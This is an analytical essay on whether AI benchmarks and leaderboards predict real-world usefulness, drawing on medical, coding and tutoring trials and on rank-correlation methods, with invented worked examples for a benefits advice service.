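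People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which would mean roughly 45% of them named one, against a third of those with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, while the models alone had averaged 56.3%.

The models caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

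Testing a chatbot on simulated users would be cheaper, and Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest doing so once the simulation has been calibrated against real data. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues shows why calibration matters. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did.

The trial tested models from 2024, and today's are much stronger. Working alone, the older models often gave wrong advice on what to do but scored about 95% on naming conditions, so more medical knowledge could improve the advice but hardly the naming. Progress on naming has to come from asking better questions and explaining the answer better. Participants were paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. The trial is strong evidence about these chatbots in this task, and a good reason for the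 advice service to test its own chatbot with real callers.

### Doctors who checked the sources

Experts can benefit more from a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. After each question, the physicians saw the answer and sources from a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer, then could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

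Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. On those figures, the system did more good than harm unless a new error is nearly five times as harmful as one that was corrected.

The sources helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, the physician switched in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support the system's answer, and in 34% if none did. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did. These last two groups are small, and physicians already leaning towards the system's answer may have read its sources more generously.

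The published counts imply that the system alone was right about 87.5% of the time, roughly five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. The physicians rejected its advice in 61 of the 171 cases where accepting it would have fixed a mistake. This doesn't show that they should have deferred to it, because the questions came from public benchmarks that may have been in the training data of the underlying model, Llama 4 Scout. The Llama 4 version scored 62.2% on open-ended questions from newer case reports, though that format is also harder.

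The study also had no group of physicians who took a second look without the system, so some of the 11.8-point gain could come from thinking again. That probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because it is so large and consistent. At the advice service, advisers who see a link to an official page should read the page to check whether it covers the caller's case, and a trial should count how often they accept wrong answers that come with a link.

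### Faster coding and the work around it

Software has the longest record of field studies, and the results have changed as the tools improved. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported two trials in which developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to make them faster, which is a reason not to rely on users' own estimates of time saved.

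The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The newcomers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). Taken at face value, both results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others from taking part. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger, but the trial provides little evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025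 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which fits that explanation.

Advisers who like the model could distort the service's trial in the same way. Assigning cases only after they arrive would prevent advisers from holding any back.

Larger studies have followed developers in their ordinary jobs, without randomisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records for 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

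AI probably caused much of that increase, though the amount is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare developers only with those who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

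The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. A single company-wide figure would therefore mislead a team that maintains old systems.

The extra output needed review, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Spending per developer on one of the tools rose about twentyfold in nine months, and a full estimate of the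 benefit would subtract that spending.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the chain from code to finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Their estimates for developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents were:

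| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The paper explains the decline by human work that AI speeds up less, such as review and deciding what to release. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, with equal weights as an illustration,

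output = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI-assisted work and H the human work that follows it. If both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and no amount of A can raise it by more than 26% unless H grows too. An advice service in which the model drafts letters instantly but one supervisor signs them all would run into the same limit.

Output that reaches the public may still not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues examined four online stores for applications. The number of new applications rose in several of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any store. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

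The 30% figure for releases could understate the benefit, because one release may now contain more improvements than before. The study also leaves out much of the software that businesses buy or write for their own use, while the company that He and colleagues observed sells its software to businesses. In both studies, measuring output at the step where AI does most of the work exaggerates the gain. The advice service would make the same mistake if it counted drafts written per hour when callers are waiting for decisions.

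### Tutors with and without a teacher

Results from education trials published in 2026 range from a substantial gain to almost none. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the largest gain, from a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers assigned 48 mathematics classrooms at random, school by school, to either normal lessons or lessons that used Gemini's tutoring feature about half the time. Teachers set the goals, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a discussion. After eight weeks of lessons, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be small or very large.

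Google helped run the trial and has an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. The comparison classrooms had teachers with the same training but no tutor. The result therefore measures the combined effect of devices, pair work, structured lessons and the model, and cannot show how much the model contributed.

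Students who started out stronger gained more. If the reported trend is a straight line, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A school that bought the tutor to help struggling students would therefore see much smaller gains than the headline figure.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial for struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen grades used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions, while other grades had their usual remedial teaching, often with other software. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is roughly the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI tutor, based on earlier research, but the trial had no such group for a direct comparison.

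Most students did not use the tutor, Khanmigo, much. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student wrote to it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Because Khanmigo had so few chances to explain anything, the trial is weak evidence about how well it teaches. The trial does provide good evidence about what happens when schools wait for students to ask for help.

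Getting students to use an AI tutor more does not always raise their achievement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half the students working independently never opened it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from human tutors added one to four minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not rise, which is unsurprising with so little use.

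Heavy use can also harm students when the model does their work for them. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. Measuring only the practice problems would have made the unrestricted version look like a success, so the advice service should occasionally test its newer advisers without the model.

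The trials can't be used to rank the tutors because the schools, students and comparisons all differed. But the largest gain came in the trial where teachers built the tutor into the lesson, and students there used it for about 15 hours on average. The teachers' involvement is a plausible cause of the difference. Researchers could test this by giving every classroom the same tutor and varying only the teacher's role.

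### Finding where the benefit disappears

The advice service can follow each case from the model to the outcome, as the medical trial did, and count how many remain right at each stage. Suppose it randomly assigns 400 cases, half to advisers with the model and half to advisers without it:

| 200 cases with the model (invented) | Right | What explains the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the complete case file | 184 | The model got 16 wrong |
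| Model given only what the caller said | 164 | Callers left out important facts |
| Answer after an adviser's check | 170 | Advisers fixed 10 errors and introduced 4 |
| Advice that the caller understood and followed | 150 | The explanation was unclear or too long |
| Correct claim submitted on time | 140 | Cases waited in a queue for approval |

Of the other 200 cases, which were handled without the model, 146 ended in a correct claim on time. The model was right 92% of the time when it had all the facts, but the callers it served did no better than the rest.

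A more accurate model could recover at most the 16 cases in the top row. The larger losses came from what callers told the model and how they interpreted its advice, so staff should first try adding a short set of questions before the model answers and a plainer summary at the end. If the biggest drop had been in the last row, it would be better to speed up approvals.

The way the service divides cases can also bias the trial. If both groups send cases to the same supervisor and the model increases the number sent, callers in the comparison group will also wait longer, which will make the model look better than it is. Assigning whole offices to work with or without the model avoids this, but the trial then needs more cases because those from the same office tend to resemble each other.

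The final difference, 140 versus 146, is only three percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The service would need about 3,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, even if every case were independent. The losses between stages are easier to measure because each row follows the same 200 cases, and a drop of 20 is large enough to act on while the trial continues.

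## Testing whether a benchmark predicts performance in use

A trial with 3,500 cases in each group takes months, and newer models will probably come out before it ends, so the advice service cannot run one for every release. A benchmark that ranked models in the same order as a trial would save much of that work. Anyone with both sets of results can check whether the rankings match.

### A worked example with six models

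Suppose the service has tried six models on randomly assigned cases and counted the cases that ended in a correct claim on time. Staff chose that outcome before they saw any results. They also have each model's leaderboard score and its score on a test of general ability:

| Model (invented) | Leaderboard | Rank | General test | Rank | Correct claims in the service | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
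| A | 88% | 1 | 90% | 1 | 75% | 2 |
| B | 86% | 2 | 87% | 2 | 78% | 1 |
| C | 83% | 3 | 79% | 4 | 71% | 4 |
| D | 81% | 4 | 82% | 3 | 74% | 3 |
| E | 74% | 5 | 71% | 5 | 63% | 6 |
| F | 70% | 6 | 66% | 6 | 66% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Every model's rank in the service is one place away from its leaderboard rank, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36 ÷ 210, or 0.83. Some researchers prefer Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The leaderboard has 12 of the 15 pairs right, so tau is (12 − 3) ÷ 15, or 0.60. Tau is usually the lower of the two for the same data, and readers should not compare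 one study's tau with another's ρ.

The three pairs that the leaderboard ranks in the wrong order are A and B, C and D, and E and F. A manager could have used it to rule out E and F, but would still have picked the second-best model.

Six models are too few to establish whether the agreement is more than chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.83 or more would occur about 3% of the time (in 21 of the 720 possible orders), or 6% counting equally strong disagreement. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.13 to 0.99. The service would need about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

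Researchers can also estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing models at random from their list and recalculating the correlation, which shows whether the agreement depends on a few models. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of bibliographic tasks, does this with 24 models. It also set a pass mark before running three of its four comparisons: a correlation of at least 0.6 with an interval entirely above zero. Setting the mark in advance makes it harder to call whatever correlation comes out good enough.

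Chance errors in either set of results pull the correlation towards zero. Roughly,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how strongly each would correlate with a repeat of itself on new cases. If both are 0.6, even a benchmark that orders the models perfectly will show a correlation of only about 0.6. A low figure may therefore mean that the trial was too small to rank the models.

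The remaining check is whether the leaderboard adds anything to what the service already knew. In the table, the general test has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the leaderboard and 0.89 with results in the service. A partial correlation removes what the general test accounts for:

(0.83 − 0.94 × 0.89) ÷ √((1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.89²)) ≈ −0.04

After accounting for scores on the general test, almost none of the leaderboard's correlation with results in the service remains. The leaderboard still predicts those results, but the general test predicts them slightly better, and a high leaderboard score is no evidence of special skill with benefits questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in other languages. On some tests written in the local language, the five best models were also the five best on a translated version of MMLU. The paper argues that rank correlation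 alone cannot justify using one test in place of the other, and also checks whether the translated version adds anything beyond model size and proficiency in the language.

### How much evidence designers provide

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues shows how far most designers are from this standard. It covers papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
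|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| At least some tasks drawn at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Tasks only from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Tasks partly from such data | 27.0% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half the definitions (47.8%) concerned ideas that people define in different ways or not clearly at all, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. More than half the designers at least partly used targeted sampling, which means mapping out the subject and deliberately choosing tasks from each part. Like random sampling, this is a sound way to choose tasks, and it covers the subject well, but the score does not then estimate how often a model would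 succeed on everyday requests.

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes designers who only argued that their tasks captured users' intentions better. Comparing a benchmark with a realistic setting also does not show that the same models do well in both. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale like Cohen's kappa).

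In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to measure construct validity statistically, using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, which could mean that the tasks share an underlying ability or just that larger models do better at everything. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

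Kearns then built a statistical model in two layers:

capability = weight × log(model size) + what size does not explain

task score = Σ (loading × capability) + error

A loading is how strongly a task depends on a capability. The calculation adjusts for guessing, then estimates five capabilities at once. Some earlier methods ignored model size, so the main "capability" they found largely reflected size. Others ignored errors in the scores. The new method did better than a version that left out model size on two measures that penalise complexity, but worse on four other measures of fit.

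In a more relevant test, Kearns hid one task and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The predictions were more accurate than those of an earlier method. The test resembles a buyer's problem fairly well, because the models whose scores were predicted are better than any used to learn the relationship. But the hidden task was another set of multiple-choice questions from the same collection, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would work with callers.

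### Commonsense tests and the tasks that need common sense

In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans ran a more direct test in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ranked 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, then on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. If the benchmarks measure a general ability, the same models should do well on both sets of tests.

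The benchmarks mostly did not predict how models ranked on the tasks. A model's rank changed by an average of six places between a benchmark and a task, which is not much better than the 7.7 or so places expected from two unrelated rankings of 23 models. On average, roughly one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task. Results varied widely by task, though. The benchmark WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the test of false beliefs, while some benchmarks had negative correlations with a test of implied meaning.

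The researchers then controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense. No correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing. With 23 models and so many adjustments, the study could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.7 or more, by the usual approximation.

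They also forecast results for an unfamiliar family of models, which is closer to what a buyer does. They fitted a formula to five families, predicted the sixth, and repeated this for each family. For false beliefs, a formula that used only size and the unrelated tests always did worse than guessing the average. With the commonsense scores added, it explained 48% of the variation in accuracy. For TRIP, which tests whether a model can follow physical changes through a story, adding them raised the share from 4% to 45%. For sarcasm and for recognising emotions in context, every version of the formula did worse than guessing the average.

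Other researchers had removed or reworded bad questions in the four benchmarks, which makes the scores more accurate, but the revised versions did not predict performance on the tasks any better. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, predicted results on the false-belief test much less well than the original did, with a correlation of 0.35.

All eight tasks are short tests, one with only 31 items, and random error on such small tests will have weakened the correlations. The software scored every test by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, which can give very different results from scoring written answers. The study shows that a commonsense score poorly predicts scores on other tests of common sense, but it did not measure how useful the models were.

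### Public and hidden tasks in an agent competition

Competitions with hidden tasks give another kind of evidence, because entrants cannot prepare for those tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such competition on industrial maintenance. Teams improved either the planning or the execution part of an agent and saw their scores on 11 public tasks. They were then tested on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar types of equipment. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest ranked the teams' code and prompts.

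Although 149 teams registered, only 20 had planning entries and 13 had execution entries in the final comparison:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 0.5 |

The planning leaderboard predicted the teams' order on the hidden tasks fairly well, but their scores on those tasks were 11 points lower on average. Some of that drop is probably the winner's curse, since the organisers used each team's best public attempt. But they did the same for execution, where the average score barely changed, so the hidden tasks were probably also harder to plan.

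The data are too limited to support the organisers' conclusion that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. With 11 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from eight tasks right to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. Changes of that size could easily be chance. If the teams were close in ability, even an excellent set of public tasks would have failed to predict the hidden order. A rerun with several hundred tasks would show whether the public execution ranking predicts the hidden one.

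The formula for the official result still gave the public scores twice the weight of the hidden ones. The organisers later tried 80 other defensible combinations of weights, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

### A proposed score for predictive validity

In June 2026 Patel and colleagues used these results in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* to argue that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their results hold up on new tasks. They propose three checks, each harder than the last. A tester can hold back some tasks at random, hold back a whole type of equipment (rank agents on chillers, then test them on hydraulic pumps), or reword the tasks and add irrelevant details. Their score for an agent is

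PV = α × average score − β × rank spread − γ × task spread

An agent loses points for rank spread, which is the standard deviation of its rank across the three checks, and for task spread, which is the range covered by the middle half of its scores on individual tasks.

Nobody has fitted the weights α, β and γ, and their values can change which agent ranks first. In an invented example, one agent has an average of 80 and a rank spread of two places, and another has an average of 76 and a rank spread of half a place. With task spread left out and α set to 1, the first agent leads by 78 to 75.5 if β is 1, but trails by 72 to 74 if β is 4. Task spread causes another problem when tasks are pass or fail. It is 1 for an agent that passes between a quarter and three-quarters of them and 0 for one that passes more, so a tiny improvement around 75% would raise the score abruptly.

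Patel and colleagues plan to choose the weights that make the new ranking agree best with ranks on the two harder checks, and they leave the form of the equation open until then. Any later test of the score would need new tasks, because a formula fitted to those checks is bound to do well on them. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) illustrates this kind of fitting with BenchAlign, a method that learns how much weight to give each benchmark question so that the total score ranks models in a chosen order. BenchAlign leaves out the questions that produced that order. The order came from software that scores answers, so the method also still needs to be tested against real use.

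Patel and colleagues state in advance what would refute their position. One condition is that ranks on familiar and new tasks correlate at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three checks. But correlations from small tests rarely reach 0.85, even when ability transfers perfectly, because chance errors lower them. The condition therefore favours their position unless the tests are long. They cite the −0.13 from the competition as partial support, but accept that its interval is too wide for the result to be more than suggestive. They also acknowledge that they have no data linking any of these rankings to outcomes in a working plant, such as how often operators overrule the agent.

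### When the order holds and the scores do not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on different grounds in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most of the criticism, including that scores seldom carry over from one dataset to another, but argues that the ranking of models does carry over. In Hardt's account, that was enough for benchmarks to drive progress, because researchers could tell which of two designs was better even if neither would reach its published accuracy on other datasets.

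The best evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two famous benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to

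new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11. Researchers had tuned their models against the old test images for years. The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, whereas they should have lost the most if their gains had come from that tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

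Later papers sometimes misdescribe this result. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* by Patel and colleagues cites it as a classic demonstration that ranks fall when the data change a little, but the original paper reports that the order was "almost exactly preserved".

Even so, the nearly unchanged ranking would not have helped anyone choose between the top models. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth, only 0.4 points behind, came first. The overall order held because the models' scores ranged from 21% to 83%, and a modest change in the images could not close gaps that wide. The new test also repeated the old task with new pictures, which is a much smaller change than moving from exam questions to callers.

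Other researchers have tested somewhat larger changes of dataset. Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt does not think that this stability extends to language models, for two reasons. One is that developers train them on different and mostly secret data, so one model may have practised more for a given test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this explanation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by giving 61 open models the same practice on each of 24 benchmarks before scoring them. On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the practice and 88% after it (a Kendall's tau of 0.52 and 0.76 respectively).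 *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on two mathematics tests with a method that needs no training examples.

Unequal practice therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Some of the remaining agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The method is also more useful to developers than to buyers. A company that plans to train a model further on its own examples should want to know which model has the most potential. But the advice service will use its model as sold, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing is still the right way to judge a model for that use.

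Hardt's second reason is that language model leaderboards combine many tests, and every way of combining rankings can produce odd results. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's ranks on three tests, and the lowest total leads. Model A beats Model B on two tests and loses on the third, so A leads with 4 to B's 5. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging accuracies avoids this problem, but a test with widely spread scores can then dominate the average.

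Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents Hardt as considering today's benchmarks broken but fixable. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo explains that Hardt's side and the critics often talk past each other because they have different uses for benchmarks in mind. A benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. The advice service needs benchmarks for both purposes. A roughly correct ranking is enough to draw up a shortlist, but to decide whether any model on it is good enough for callers, the service needs a score that predicts performance in its own work, which even Hardt does not promise.

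### What has been validated for the newer tests

Tests of changing facts, repeated success and practical work avoid many faults of older benchmarks, but researchers still need to check what scores on these tests predict.

| Kind of test | What researchers have checked | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts, such as FreshQA, TDBench and ViAdminShift | Answers, against official records, databases or people's searches | Models' ranks with outdated answers given to real users |
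| Forecasts, as in ForecastBench | Predictions, against what happened | Models' ranks with the quality of decisions people make from the forecasts |
| Repeated success, such as Humanity's First Exam | Results over several runs and wordings, and human answers to the same prompts | Models' ranks with failures in daily service |
| Trials of practical work | Outcomes for the people taking part | Results with another model, place or year |

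Most checks on benchmarks of changing facts look at whether the answer key is right. These checks are necessary, and older benchmarks often lacked them, but a correct key does not show that the model with the fewest outdated answers about Vietnamese provinces will also give the fewest about British benefits. A model's knowledge can vary a great deal even within one reform. A first step would be to rank 20 models on two tests of changing facts from different countries. If the rankings barely agreed, neither test would be much use to a third country.

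Repeated success is clearly relevant to use, but the questions in such a test may not be typical. Humanity's First Exam selected prompts that earlier models had failed on, so nobody knows whether models would rank in the same order in a service. For agents, researchers have begun to compare leaderboards with one another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) checks one leaderboard's order of models against four outside benchmarks. If the leaderboard includes a close counterpart of an outside benchmark, the study removes that counterpart before comparing them, so that similar tasks do not count on both sides. The precaution is sensible, but a benchmark could qualify with only six models in common, and two tests may agree because they leave out the same aspects of performance.

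Trials measure the outcome itself, so they need no separate proof that they predict it, but they cover few models. The medical trial with the public compared only three chatbots, so a benchmark that ranked them at random would match the trial's order one time in six. Trial results also go out of date, perhaps quickly, as METR's two rounds with programmers suggest.

The advice service can avoid part of the problem by drawing its test questions at random from last year's calls. The score then directly estimates accuracy on calls like those, and staff can calculate its standard error. They don't need to show that performance on one kind of question predicts performance on another. They would still have to check whether right answers lead to correct claims, because in the invented trial many did not.

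Testing the public leaderboard itself would take more models than one service can try, but several services could share the work. Suppose ten services each try two models and record which does better. If the leaderboard had no predictive value, the higher-ranked model would do better in at least nine of the ten trials only about 1% of the time. Each service should choose two models released at about the same time. Newer models tend to be better, so the leaderboard might otherwise predict the winners no better than the release dates would.
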